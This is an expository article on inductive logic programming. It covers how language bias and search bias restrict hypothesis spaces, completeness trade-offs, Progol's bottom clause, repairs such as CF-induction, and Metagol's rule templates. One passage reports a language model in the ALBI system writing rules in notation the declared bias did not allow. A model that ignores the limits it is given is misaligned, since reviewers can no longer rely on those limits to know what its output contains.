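# Restricting the hypothesis space of rule learners, and what it costs in completeness and buys in interpretability

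## What a rule learner searches, and how the search is bounded

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns logical rules from examples. The user supplies known facts, along with cases where a relation holds and cases where it does not, and the program looks for if-then rules that tell the cases apart. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991. The survey *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes how King and colleagues used an ILP system called Golem in 1992 to learn when one drug is more active than another. One of Golem's rules, which a chemist can read and disagree with, ranks two drugs by the chemical groups at three numbered positions on each molecule and by how flexible those groups are.

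Without limits, the number of possible rule sets is infinite, so the designer of a rule learner has to restrict which ones the program may consider. A restriction can exclude rules the user wanted, but it can also keep the output short and uniform enough for a person to check.

### Rules, examples and the learning task

A rule (also called a clause) has one conclusion, the head, and a list of conditions, the body. In the notation of the programming language Prolog the head comes first, the sign `:-` means "if", and commas mean "and":

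```
last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B).
```

The rule means that B is the last element of the list A if C is A reversed and B is the first element of C. The predicates `last`, `reverse` and `head` are names of relations, and the capital letters are variables. A predicate together with its arguments is called a literal.

This rule comes from *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020), which introduced the ILP system Popper. The task is to learn `last` from four examples, in which names are written as lists of letters. The positive examples are that the last letter of "laura" is a and that of "penelope" is e. The negative examples, which the rules must not reproduce, are that the last letter of "emma" is m and that of "james" is e.

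The learner also receives background knowledge, which consists of already written facts and rules whose predicates it may use in new rules. Here the predicates are `head` (the first element of a list), `tail` (the list without its first element), `reverse`, and `empty` (true of a list with no elements).

A hypothesis is a candidate set of rules, and the hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses that the learner may consider. A hypothesis is a solution if, together with the background knowledge, it entails every positive example and no negative example. Rules entail a statement if the statement is true in every situation in which the rules are true. If some examples are mislabelled, there may be no solution, and many learners then look for a hypothesis that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

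The same task has a solution that does without `reverse`, and Cropper and Dumančić use it as a running example:

```
last(L,X) :- head(L,X), tail(L,T), empty(T).
last(L,X) :- tail(L,T), last(T,X).
```

The second rule is recursive, since `last` occurs in its own definition, and this lets the two rules handle lists of any length. To find the last letter of "ra", Prolog uses the second rule to remove the r, then looks for the last letter of "a". Nothing remains after that letter, so the first rule applies and returns a.

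### Three things that go by the name of completeness

ILP papers call a hypothesis complete when it entails every positive example, a property more clearly called coverage. They also call a learner complete when it is guaranteed to return a solution whenever its hypothesis space contains one, which is search completeness. Restricting the hypothesis space causes expressive loss if it removes a solution that the unrestricted language has.

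A space of five hypotheses is enough to distinguish them. Four of the rules below come from Cropper and Morel's illustration, and the rule named "tail reversed" is half of a two-rule hypothesis there.

| Name | Rule | Positives covered | Negatives covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | `last(A,B) :- head(A,B).` | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Second | `last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B).` | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
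| Both ends | `last(A,B) :- head(A,B), reverse(A,C), head(C,B).` | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reversed | `last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B).` | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Tail reversed | `last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), reverse(C,D), head(D,B).` | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

"Second" covers all the positive examples by accident, because the second letter of "laura" is a and the second letter of "penelope" is e. But the second letter of "emma" is m, so the rule also entails a negative example and is not a solution.

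Suppose a learner tries all five, shortest first. It returns "reversed", which is the optimal hypothesis if cost means the number of literals, since it has three and "tail reversed" has four. This learner is search-complete. Now suppose a second learner starts from "first" and only ever adds conditions to the rule it has. It reaches "both ends", finds that this also covers nothing, and stops, missing both solutions in the space. Real systems can fail in much the same way. TILDE, a learner of logical decision trees, keeps a new condition only if the score improves, and Cropper and Dumančić note that it can get stuck when a good rule is long and the steps towards it bring no gain.

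If `reverse` is then removed from the background knowledge, only "first" and "second" remain. The exhaustive learner tries both and reports that there is no solution, which is true of the space it searched. Its search is still complete, because completeness only applies within that space. The choice of predicates had already excluded the solution. *Inductive Logic Programming for Relational Knowledge Discovery* (Lavrac, Dzeroski and Numao, 1999) distinguishes the two sources of failure as language bias, which determines the hypothesis space, and search bias, which restricts how the learner moves through it.

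A solution also only has to fit the examples, so losing one does not always hurt the user. "Tail reversed" fits all four examples but fails on a one-letter list, because nothing is left to reverse once the first letter is removed. A worse solution has two rules, one that gives the fifth letter as the last and one that gives the eighth. It also fits all four examples, because "laura" has five letters and "penelope" has eight. Written with `head` and `tail`, the eighth-letter rule needs nine variables, so a limit of three variables per rule would exclude this memorised solution and keep both "reversed" and the recursive program.

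### Subsumption and entailment

Testing every hypothesis separately would take too much computation for most learners, so most order the space by generality and use the order to discard hypotheses without testing them. If a rule fails to cover a positive example, every more specific rule also fails to cover it, and if a rule covers a negative example, every more general rule covers it too. In the table, "both ends" is "first" with two more conditions, so once "first" fails to cover "laura", the learner can discard "both ends" without testing it.

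Rule learners nearly always use subsumption, a test on the written form of rules, to decide whether one rule is at least as general as another. Entailment would be the natural measure, with a rule counting as at least as general as any rule it entails. Subsumption treats a rule as the set of its literals, with the conditions negated. Rule C subsumes rule D if some substitution for the variables of C turns every literal of C into a literal of D. For instance, `f(A,B) :- head(A,B)` subsumes `f(X,Y) :- head(X,Y), odd(Y)` because substituting X for A and Y for B turns both literals of the first rule into literals of the second.

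If one rule subsumes another, it also entails it. The converse fails, as an example from Idestam-Almquist, in *Generalization of Clauses under Implication*, makes plain:

```
C:  p(f(X)) :- p(X).
D:  p(f(f(Y))) :- p(Y).
```

Here p can be read as "is a number" and f as "plus one". Applying C twice gives D, so C entails D. But C does not subsume D, because matching the heads requires replacing X with f(Y), which turns the condition of C into p(f(Y)), and this does not occur in D.

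Rule learners settle for subsumption, a weaker test than entailment, for computational reasons. Robinson proved in 1965 that subsumption between clauses is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always halts with the right answer. The problem is NP-complete, so every known procedure can take exponential time in the worst case, although Lavrac and colleagues point out that the structure of the data often makes the matching much faster. Schmidt-Schauss proved in 1988 that entailment between clauses is undecidable, so no procedure can settle it in all cases. Niblett claimed in the same year that entailment is decidable for rules with a single conclusion, but Marcinkowski and Pacholski refuted him in 1992.

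Using subsumption in place of entailment causes problems with recursion. Lavrac and colleagues attribute the difference between the two relations to clauses that can combine with themselves, as C does above; subsumption and entailment coincide in a language that forbids such clauses. Idestam-Almquist gives an example of what can go wrong in a language that permits them. From "1 is a number if 0 is" and "3 is a number if 1 is", the least general generalisation under subsumption is that X+1 is a number if anything at all is a number. Under entailment it is that X+1 is a number if X is, which is the rule one would want in a definition of the natural numbers.

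### Kinds of language bias

Language bias is the collective name for the declared limits that define a hypothesis space. The choice of logic is already one of them. Prolog programs can express any computation, and in consequence nobody can decide in general what they entail. Datalog, a fragment of Prolog without compound terms such as lists, is decidable, but a user cannot easily write `last` in it. Within a chosen logic, designers mostly use these limits:

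- **Allowed predicates.** `body_pred(tail,2)` lets Popper put `tail`, with two arguments, in the body of a rule.
- **Modes and types.** `modeb(*,tail(+list,-list))` permits `tail` in a body any number of times, provided that its first argument is a list already present in the rule; its second argument is then a list that the literal produces.
- **Number of variables.** `#maxv(2)` allows at most two variables in a rule.
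- **Number of literals.** `max_body(3)` allows at most three conditions in a rule.
- **Number of rules.** `max_clauses(2)` allows at most two rules in a hypothesis.
- **Templates.** `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)` fixes the shape of a rule and leaves the learner to fill in the predicates P, Q and R. ILP papers call such templates metarules.

All of these restrict the form of a hypothesis. A designer can also restrict its behaviour, for example by requiring that the learned relation give only one output for each input.

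A few declarations can generate many rules. ILASP is a system that learns answer set programs, which are logic programs that may include choices and prohibitions. Its documentation page *Mode Declarations* gives an example bias of seven lines, with three predicates, two constants and at most two variables. This bias generates 52 rules, even though ILASP leaves out some that could never be part of an optimal solution. Without a limit on hypothesis size, these rules can form 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, rule sets. ILASP caps the size at 15 by default, but according to its documentation some tasks need a larger cap, so a user who overlooks the default may miss a solution.

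Cropper and Dumančić regard the choice of bias as one of the major problems holding ILP back from wide use. A bias that is too weak makes the search intractable, while one that is too strong may exclude the solution. In the `last` task, for example, a template-based learner without a recursive template cannot find a program that works for lists of every length, even with every background predicate it needs. In favour of tight spaces, they cite a result by Blumer and colleagues that, of two spaces that both contain the target, the smaller one leads to fewer errors. However, the user does not know the target when setting the limits, and so cannot be sure that the smaller space contains it.

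The component that proposes hypotheses must also obey the declared limits. Popper uses a constraint solver, which can propose nothing outside the declared space. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) replaces the solver with a large language model and still uses Prolog to test the hypotheses. With each of three models, the system solved all 30 tasks in the paper's benchmark, as Popper did. It averaged 1.4 to 1.7 rounds of proposing and testing, compared with Popper's 6.8, but took four to twenty times as long. The search is also no longer complete. Popper can establish that the space holds no solution by exhausting it, whereas a language model that runs out of attempts may have missed one.

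The declared bias did not hold either. Benterki and colleagues gave the models the list of allowed predicates, but in nine of the ten program-synthesis tasks GPT 5.4 Pro rewrote rules in Prolog's built-in list notation, which the bias had not declared. It turned `f(A) :- head(A,B), even(B), tail(A,C), f(C)`, for example, into `f([A|B]) :- even(A), f(B)`. The new rule is shorter and probably easier to read, but a reviewer could not have relied on the declarations to know what a learned rule might contain.

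### How large a bounded space is

Cropper and Morel prove an upper bound on the number of hypotheses that a set of limits allows. Let h be the number of predicates allowed in heads and b the number allowed in bodies. Let a be the largest number of arguments that any of them takes, v the number of variables allowed in a rule, m the number of conditions allowed in a rule, and n the number of rules allowed in a hypothesis. Write C(x,k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of x. Then the number of possible rules is at most

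R = h·vᵃ × [C(b·vᵃ, 1) + … + C(b·vᵃ, m)]

and the number of hypotheses is at most

C(R, 1) + … + C(R, n).

Each of a predicate's *a* argument places can take any of *v* variables, so the predicate yields *v*ᵃ different literals. A rule pairs one head literal with a set of up to *m* body literals, and a hypothesis is a set of up to *n* rules.

In this example for the `last` task, the only head predicate is `last` and the body predicates are `head`, `tail` and `reverse`, each with two arguments. A rule can have up to three variables and two conditions, and a hypothesis can have up to two rules. Each predicate yields 3² = 9 literals, so there are 9 possible heads and 27 possible conditions. There are 27 bodies with one condition and 351 with two, or 378 in all. Multiplying by the 9 heads gives 3,402 rules. There are therefore 3,402 hypotheses of one rule and 5,785,101 of two rules, or 5,788,503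 in all.

| | Three variables | Four variables | Room for the recursive program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body predicates | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Conditions per rule | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Variables per rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Possible heads | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| Possible conditions | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Possible bodies | 378 | 1,176 | 7,806 |
| Possible rules | 3,402 | 18,816 | 70,254 |
| Hypotheses of at most two rules | 5,788,503 | 177,030,336 | 2,467,847,385 |

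One more variable multiplies the space by about 31. Neither of the two smaller spaces contains the recursive program, whose first rule has three conditions and uses `empty`, and whose second rule has `last` in its body. The last column makes room for it: the body predicates are now `head`, `tail`, `empty` and `last`, with up to three conditions per rule. The bound rises to almost 2.5 billion hypotheses, for a program of two lines. (The formula treats `empty` as if it took two arguments, so this figure is somewhat too high.)

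The bounded space still contains many duplicate hypotheses. For example, `last(A,B) :- head(A,B)` and `last(B,A) :- head(B,A)` count as two rules, though they differ only in their variable names. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, add constraints that remove some of these duplicates, and report solving times falling from over an hour to 17 seconds. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025), which describes a task with 3,183,545 possible rules, uses the background knowledge to delete rules that cannot belong to an optimal hypothesis, whatever concept is being learned. Both methods shrink the space without losing the best solution, whereas a tighter limit on variables or conditions may exclude it.

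### Interpretability and audit

Limits on the hypothesis space can serve interpretability as well as speed. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen for its domain, that make it easier for people to understand. They frame learning as minimising error plus a penalty for being hard to interpret, subject to hard constraints on the model's form. An ILP task fits this pattern closely, since the language bias supplies the hard constraints and a preference for fewer literals acts as the penalty.

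Interpretability in this sense is a property of a model's form. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) gives the example of Newton's law of gravitation, which is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. Shortness is a different property. Rudin and colleagues treat sparsity as often one component of interpretability, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats it as one possible constraint among several. Logical notation is not enough to make a model interpretable either. Cropper and Dumančić give a correct learned program, written entirely in rules, that decodes a simple cipher, and they call it long and difficult to read.

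An audit, which is more specific than a reading, is a check by a person or a program of what a learned model does and whether it has a given fault. For example, an audit of "tail reversed" might ask whether the rule handles every non-empty list. It fails on a list of one letter, which a person can find by following the rule on that list and a program can find by running that case. Unlike ratings of how clear a model looks, audit questions have right answers, so an experimenter can plant a fault and measure how many people find it and how fast.

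Two claims about bounded rule learners are therefore open to test. The first is that a bound excludes solutions. This happens in the `last` task, but we can't tell from one example how often it happens on problems people care about, or how much accuracy is lost. Rudin and colleagues say there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but grant that accuracy nearly always suffers when a model has to be extremely small. The second claim is that a bound makes the result easier to check. Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. That argument is plausible, but it is about notation, and it would take an experiment with readers to find out whether they catch more faults in rules when the learner is bounded.

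## How Progol bounds its search by a single example

Users normally limit the predicates, variables and conditions for a whole learning task before the program processes any examples. Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, added a limit that comes from the data. His system Progol picks one positive example, derives what the background knowledge implies about it, and considers only rules made from those facts. This space is small enough to search completely, so Muggleton could prove that Progol returns the best rule in that space. But the limit also excludes some correct rules, and ILP researchers have since proposed several ways to recover them.

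### Building the bottom clause

Muggleton calls the underlying reasoning inverse entailment. Let B be the background knowledge, e an example and H the rule to be learned. H explains e if B and H together entail e. This holds exactly when B and the negation of e together entail the negation of H. Since B and e are known before learning starts, a program can derive consequences from B and the negation of e, then negate them to get candidates for H.

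Progol derives only the simplest consequences, single facts about particular objects. Negating all of them together gives one long rule, with the example as its head and the derived facts as its conditions. This rule, called the bottom clause, is the most specific one Progol considers.

In the `last` task, for instance, one example is that the last letter of "laura" is a. Suppose the mode declarations allow `head`, `tail` and `reverse` in the body, each with a list as input. Progol writes A for "laura" and B for a, then applies every predicate to every list it has. The first round gives the first letter C, the tail D ("aura") and the reversed word E ("arual"). A second round applies the same predicates to D and E:

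```
last(A,B) :- head(A,C), tail(A,D), reverse(A,E),
             head(D,B), tail(D,F), reverse(D,G),
             head(E,B), tail(E,H), reverse(E,A).
```

B appears twice in the body because "aura" and "arual" both begin with "a". The last condition leads back to A because reversing a word twice restores it.

Progol then considers only rules that subsume the bottom clause. The solution `last(A,B) :- reverse(A,E), head(E,B)` qualifies, since both of its conditions are there. The rule `last(A,B) :- head(A,B)` does not, because "laura" begins with l. There are 45 ways to choose one or two of the nine conditions, compared with 378 possible bodies in the earlier count for these predicates with three variables. (Progol's true number is somewhat higher, because it may also use two variables where the bottom clause repeats one.)

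Muggleton proves an upper bound on the length of the bottom clause. Let M be the number of mode declarations, r the largest number of answers that Progol accepts from one call to a predicate, j⁺ and j⁻ the largest numbers of inputs and outputs that a predicate has, and i the number of rounds. The bottom clause then has at most

(r·M·j⁺·j⁻)^(i·j⁺)

literals. In the example, M is 4 and i is 2, while the other quantities are 1, so the bound is 16; the clause has ten literals, counting its head. The exponent grows with the number of rounds and of inputs, so both have to stay small. Progol's default is three rounds, and Muggleton reports that with fewer than ten declarations the clause usually has fewer than 100 literals.

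### What Progol guarantees for one rule

The search starts from the most general rule and adds conditions from the bottom clause. Progol scores a finished rule by the number of positive examples it covers, minus the number of negative examples it covers, minus the number of its conditions. Muggleton calls this score compression, since a good rule replaces many examples with few conditions. Adding a condition can never increase the number of positives covered, so Progol can calculate the best score any extension of a rule could reach. It drops a rule if no extension could score above zero, and stops once no remaining candidate could beat the best rule found.

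Muggleton's theorem applies to the rules that this search can reach within the user's cap on conditions. If any of these rules explains the chosen example, covers no negative example and scores above zero, Progol returns one with the highest score. Otherwise it reports no compression and leaves the example as a separate fact. With only the two positive examples of the `last` task, the correct rule would score 2 − 2 = 0, and Progol would learn nothing. In Muggleton's own test on `last`, Progol learned two rules from seven positive and five negative examples in 0.066 seconds on a 1990s workstation.

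Progol's search can miss rules even when they subsume the bottom clause. It goes through the bottom clause's conditions in the order listed and never goes back, and each condition may use only inputs that the head or an earlier condition has supplied. Muggleton gives the example of learning multiplication by the rule that x times v equals (x − 1) times v, plus v, which has to multiply first and then add to the result. If the bottom clause lists the additions before the multiplications, Progol cannot build the rule. Muggleton lists this incompleteness among the unsolved problems.

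He also proves that every rule the search produces obeys the mode declarations, so a reviewer can rely on the declarations in a way that was not possible with the language model in Benterki and colleagues' system. Each condition of a learned rule also matches a fact that Progol derived about the chosen example, so a reviewer can check the rule against that example one condition at a time.

### Learning a set of rules one at a time

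Most tasks need several rules, and Progol learns them one by one. It takes the first positive example in the input file, builds its bottom clause, finds the best rule and adds it to the background knowledge. It then deletes the examples that the new rule explains and starts again with the first remaining example. The loop always ends, because each round removes at least one example.

The guarantee for a single rule does not extend to the set. Suppose there are twelve positive examples and three available rules, each with one condition and covering no negatives. Rule P covers examples 1 to 6, Q covers 7 to 12, and R covers 4 to 10. The best set is P and Q. If example 5 comes first in the file, Progol compares P, which scores 6 − 1 = 5, with R, which scores 7 − 1 = 6, and keeps R. Examples 1, 2, 3, 11 and 12 remain, so it also needs P and Q and ends with three rules instead of two. If example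 1 comes first, it finds P and then Q.

The order of the examples can therefore change the rules a user sees. Someone auditing the longer set might search the data for a reason for R, when R is there only because example 5 came first.

Another drawback of learning one rule at a time is that each new rule must explain the chosen example with only the background knowledge to help. Yoshitaka Yamamoto's *Research on Logic and Computation in Hypothesis Finding* (2010) gives a small case where this is impossible. The background knowledge is that an arc leads from a to b, and that a path leads from X to Z if an arc leads from X to some Y and a path leads from Y to Z. The example is that a path leads from a to c. A natural explanation adds the missing fact that an arc leads from b to c and the missing rule that every arc is a path. Neither addition explains the example without the other.

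### A correct rule outside the space

The usual illustration of what the bottom clause excludes is about odd and even numbers. ILP papers call it Yamamoto's example, after Akihiro Yamamoto, who settled in 1997 which rules inverse entailment can find. Write s(X) for X + 1. The background knowledge is:

```
even(0).
even(s(X)) :- odd(X).
```

The only example is that 3 is odd, or `odd(s(s(s(0))))`, and the rule to be learned is:

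```
odd(s(X)) :- even(X).
```

This rule explains the example. Since 0 is even, the rule implies that 1 is odd. The background knowledge then implies that 2 is even, and a second use of the rule implies that 3 is odd.

Before learning, however, the background knowledge proves only that 0 is even. The bottom clause is therefore `odd(s(s(s(0)))) :- even(0)`. The head of the correct rule matches the head of this clause only when X is 2, which makes the rule's condition "2 is even". That condition is not in the bottom clause, so the correct rule does not subsume it and Progol cannot find the rule. The rule `odd(s(s(s(X)))) :- even(X)` does subsume the bottom clause. It is true of all numbers, but with the background knowledge it proves only that 3, 7, 11 and so on are odd, and misses 1 and 5.

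Progol misses the correct rule because it derives only single facts. The negation of that rule is that some even number has a successor that is not odd. This follows from the background knowledge and the assumption that 3 is not odd. If 1 is not odd, the even number is 0. If 1 is odd, then 2 is even, and the number is 2. But the premises don't determine which case holds, and the bottom clause contains only facts that hold in both.

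*Completing Inverse Entailment* (Muggleton, 1998) states Yamamoto's general result that the method can derive a rule exactly when the rule subsumes the example relative to the background knowledge, in Plotkin's sense. Roughly, one use of the rule on facts already available must be enough to produce the example. A rule fails this test if it has to be used twice and the second use depends on a fact that only the first can supply.

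Progol can still learn recursive rules if the user supplies the intermediate facts. If the user adds the fact that 1 is odd to the background knowledge, Progol can prove that 2 is even. The bottom clause for 3 then contains "2 is even", and the correct rule subsumes it. So the choice of examples partly determines the hypothesis space, and a user who does not know the rule may not know which examples to add.

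### Repairs and their price

Muggleton's own repair, sketched in his 1995 paper, enlarges the bottom clause. The conditions stay the same, but the head may be any other statement with the same predicate that is not already known to be true. In the number example, this adds `odd(s(0)) :- even(0)`, which the correct rule subsumes. It also adds `odd(s(s(0))) :- even(0)`, which is subsumed by the rule that X + 2 is odd whenever X is even, but that rule does not prove that 3 is odd. The program therefore has to check whether each rule explains the example, which was unnecessary before because every rule that subsumes the original bottom clause does.

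In 1998 Muggleton proved that an enlarged bottom set makes inverse entailment complete for Horn theories, which are sets of clauses with at most one conclusion each. *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming*, a 2021 dissertation, adds that the enlargement made the method unsound, as Muggleton noted. He also showed that, for rules without function symbols such as s, the set has at most p(c + 1)ᵏ members, where p is the number of predicates, c the number of constants and k the maximum number of arguments per predicate. With five predicates and 50 constants, that is at most 13,005 members if the predicates take two arguments and 663,255 if they take three. The original bottom clause usually has fewer than 100 literals.

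CF-induction, which Katsumi Inoue introduced in 2004, derives whole clauses from the background knowledge and the negated example, as well as single facts. As Yamamoto describes the procedure, the user chooses particular instances of these clauses, the program negates them, and the user generalises the result while the program checks that it stays consistent with the background knowledge. In the number example, one could choose these three statements:

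- 0 is even.
- If 1 is odd, then 2 is even.
- 3 is not odd.

Negating all three together gives two rules: if 0 is even, then 1 or 3 is odd; and if 0 and 2 are even, then 3 is odd. The correct rule subsumes both, with X = 0 in the first and X = 2 in the second. Including the conditional about 1 and 2, which no single fact could express, recovers the correct rule.

CF-induction is complete, meaning that every hypothesis that explains the examples and fits the declared language can be reached by some series of choices, even if the hypothesis has several rules or a rule has "or" in its conclusion. Finding that series is hard because there can be so many choices. Yamamoto notes that there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to drop literals from a set of n. Another operation, inverse resolution, replaces a clause with two clauses that jointly imply it, and there can be infinitely many such pairs.

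Yamamoto, Inoue and Iwanuma (2011), in *Inverse subsumption for complete explanatory induction*, set out to reduce these choices. Yamamoto's thesis explains the approach with a case in which p(a) is known, the example is p(f(f(a))), and the target is the two rules "p(f(a)) if p(a)" and "p(f(f(a))) if p(f(a))". Negating the conjunction of the known fact and the negated example gives only "p(f(f(a))) if p(a)". The two target rules together imply this rule, but neither subsumes it, so CF-induction would need inverse resolution to get from it to the target.

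The remedy is to add a statement that is always true, "p(f(a)) or not p(f(a))", before negating. The result then splits into "p(f(f(a))) if p(a) and p(f(a))" and "p(f(a)) or p(f(f(a))) if p(a)". Each target rule subsumes one of these, so the generalisation step can use subsumption instead of inverse resolution without losing completeness. Someone still has to decide which instances and which always-true statements to include.

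Kimber, Broda and Russo stay closer to Progol with Induction on Failure, a method for learning Horn clauses. When the method cannot prove a condition of a new rule, it looks for another rule that proves it. In the number example, it can use "3 is odd if 2 is even", then explain why 2 is even with "1 is odd if 0 is even", and generalise both to the correct rule. *Imparo is complete by inverse subsumption* (2014) proves that an extension of their system can derive any set of Horn rules that explains a single example, but the proof does not limit how long the search may take.

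### A case from metabolism

Yamamoto's main argument for completeness comes from biology. An incomplete learner may miss a better hypothesis than the one it returns, and biologists have to pay for the experiments that test the result. His thesis presents a problem that he says the earlier incomplete systems could not solve.

The problem is a small model of metabolism in which six reactions connect five substances, A to E. The background knowledge includes two rules about how active reactions change concentrations, and the fact that the concentration of A is rising. The observations are that D is rising while C and E are falling. The learner has to work out which reactions are active, but the known rules cannot explain why E is falling. It therefore has to find a missing rule as well as missing facts, as in the example of arcs and paths.

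Yamamoto obtained two hypotheses with CF-induction. One adds the rule that E falls if the reaction from D to E is inactive and the reaction from E to C is active. The other adds a more general rule, that a substance falls if the substance it is made from is rising but the reaction between them is inactive. Both come with a list of active and inactive reactions. Yamamoto considers the rule about E a reasonable answer.

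He also tested whether facts about reactions would be enough without a new rule. He held back each observation in turn and counted how many of the minimal explanations of the other two also predicted it. The results were 8 of 21 for C, 2 of 22 for D and 7 of 22 for E. This supports his view that the missing rules matter, although he did not run the same test on the two hypotheses with new rules.

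The case shows that an incomplete learner can miss useful hypotheses, but it is weaker evidence that a complete learner would find them unaided. For the hypothesis with the rule about E, CF-induction produced 34 clauses, from which Yamamoto selected the relevant ones by hand. He then removed 9 of the 18 literals in the negated result. For the more general hypothesis, he chose among 221 clauses and removed 15 of 27 literals. These choices are easier for someone who already knows which hypothesis to look for. Part of the gap between Progol and CF-induction also comes from the language, since one of the background rules requires a reaction to be inactive and Progol's Horn clauses cannot express this kind of negation.

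Another of Yamamoto's experiments used data on 76 enzyme reactions and 31 substances. Progol 5.0, a later version of the system, returned one explanation, while CF-induction returned that one and 65 others. A biologist using CF-induction would see the explanations Progol missed, but would still need some way to choose among all 66.

### Why the incomplete method stayed in use

Many tasks do not need the excluded rules. If the concept being learned does not appear in the body of its own rules or in the background knowledge, an explanation of one example uses a rule only once, and the problem with odd and even numbers cannot arise. Classification tasks in chemistry and biology often have this form.

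Protein folds are one example. About 300 folds were known when Yamamoto wrote, and the 20 most common covered half of known proteins. He reports that Progol predicted these 20 with a cross-validated accuracy of around 70%, higher on average than other machine learning methods. One of its rules assigns a protein to a fold called the four-helical up-and-down bundle if it has a long helix at one of the first three positions and another helix after it. A biologist can check this against a diagram of the protein. The rule never refers to another protein's fold, so using it once is enough to classify a protein.

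Progol was also fast. Muggleton's largest test problem was to recognise illegal positions in a chess endgame from 341 positive and 655 negative examples, and Progol learned four rules for it in 17.3 seconds. Most of the other problems took less than a second. Muggleton describes the times as comparable to those of FOIL, an earlier learner whose heuristic search lacks Progol's guarantee for each rule.

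Ashwin Srinivasan, who wrote the first Prolog version of Progol, later developed Aleph, which uses the same method. Aleph outlasted Progol as a reference system, and developers of new ILP systems were still comparing their results with Aleph's in the 2020s.

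## How Metagol bounds its search by rule templates

Progol builds each rule from the facts about one example, so it has difficulty learning recursive rules and cannot introduce new predicates. Metagol, a later system from Muggleton's group at Imperial College London, searches for a whole set of rules at once and can do both. The user bounds the search by listing the shapes a rule may take. *Meta-interpretive learning of higher-order dyadic datalog* (Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2015) describes the method.

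### Filling in a template

Metagol's user typically supplies a handful of templates, or metarules, with variables in place of predicate names:

| Name | Template | A rule of this shape |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `P(A,B) :- Q(A,B).` | `parent(A,B) :- mother(A,B).` |
| Inverse | `P(A,B) :- Q(B,A).` | `child(A,B) :- parent(B,A).` |
| Chain | `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).` | `grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).` |
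| Tail recursion | `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), P(C,B).` | `ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,C), ancestor(C,B).` |

Metagol chooses the predicate names while it proves the examples. To prove a statement, an ordinary Prolog interpreter looks for a rule whose head matches it. Metagol also looks for a template whose head matches, picks names for the template's predicates and records the choice. It can reuse that choice in later proofs. Once Metagol has proved all the positive examples, the recorded choices make up a hypothesis. If this hypothesis entails a negative example, Metagol goes back to its most recent choice and tries the next option.

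Suppose Metagol has only the chain template for the `last` task and tries `head`, `tail` and `reverse` in that order. It first has to prove that the last letter of "laura" is a. If Q is `head`, then C is the letter l, and no predicate leads from l to a. If Q is `tail`, then C is "aura", and `head` leads from "aura" to a. Metagol records `last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B)`, which also proves the example about "penelope". But the rule also entails the negative example about "emma", so Metagol backtracks. With `reverse` for Q and `head` for R, it gets a rule that proves both positive examples and neither negative one, and returns it.

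Each template has an order test that prevents endless proofs. For the chain template, P must rank above Q and R in a fixed ordering of the predicates, so a predicate cannot appear in its own definition. The tail recursion template drops this restriction for its second condition but requires the objects A, C and B to come in order, so every step brings the proof closer to its end.

Metagol looks for a program of one rule, then of two, and so on, so it returns a solution with the fewest rules in its space. Progol does not guarantee this for a set of rules. Metagol can also handle the odd and even numbers example, on which Progol failed. Muggleton and colleagues report that it learned a definition of even numbers by inventing a second predicate, which turned out to mean "odd", and defining each in terms of the other.

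### Counting the programs

Cropper and Tourret (2019), in *Logical reduction of metarules*, prove an upper bound on the size of this space. Let m now be the number of templates, each with two conditions, p the number of predicate names and n the number of rules. A template has three places for a predicate, one in the head and two in the body. Each place can take any of the p names, so one template yields at most p³ rules and m templates yield at most m·p³. Choosing n of these rules gives at most

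(m·p³)ⁿ

programs. With three templates, ten names and three rules, there are at most 3,000 possible rules and 3,000³, or 2.7 × 10¹⁰, programs. The ten names include any that Metagol invents, which can be up to two in a program of three rules.

In the `last` task, the chain template and four names (`last`, `head`, `tail` and `reverse`) give at most 64 rules and 4,096 programs of up to two rules. The earlier limits of three variables and two conditions allowed 3,402 rules and 5,788,503 hypotheses for the same predicates. Longer templates quickly undo this reduction. With ten names, a template with five conditions has six places to fill and allows up to a million rules, compared with 1,000 for a template with two conditions.

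### Longer rules from invented predicates

A great-grandparent is a parent of a parent of a parent, which takes three conditions. None of the templates above has more than two, but Metagol can split the rule with the help of a new predicate:

```
great_grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), parent(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
```

Both rules follow the chain template, and `inv` means "grandparent". Replacing `inv(A,C)` with its definition gives back the three-condition rule, so the limit of two conditions doesn't reduce what Metagol can express here. ILP researchers call introducing a new predicate like `inv` predicate invention.

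Muggleton and colleagues give Metagol a harder version, with only `father` and `mother` as background knowledge. The smallest solution it finds has four rules and two invented predicates, `ggparent_1` and `ggparent_2`. Two of the rules make `ggparent_2(A,B)` true if A is the father or the mother of B. Another uses the chain template to define `ggparent_1` as `ggparent_2` applied twice, and the last defines the target, `ggparent`, as `ggparent_1` followed by `ggparent_2`.

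Without invented predicates, defining great-grandparent would take eight rules of three conditions each, one for every sequence of fathers and mothers. Muggleton and colleagues limit each rule to two conditions partly because short templates force Metagol to invent more predicates, which it can then reuse.

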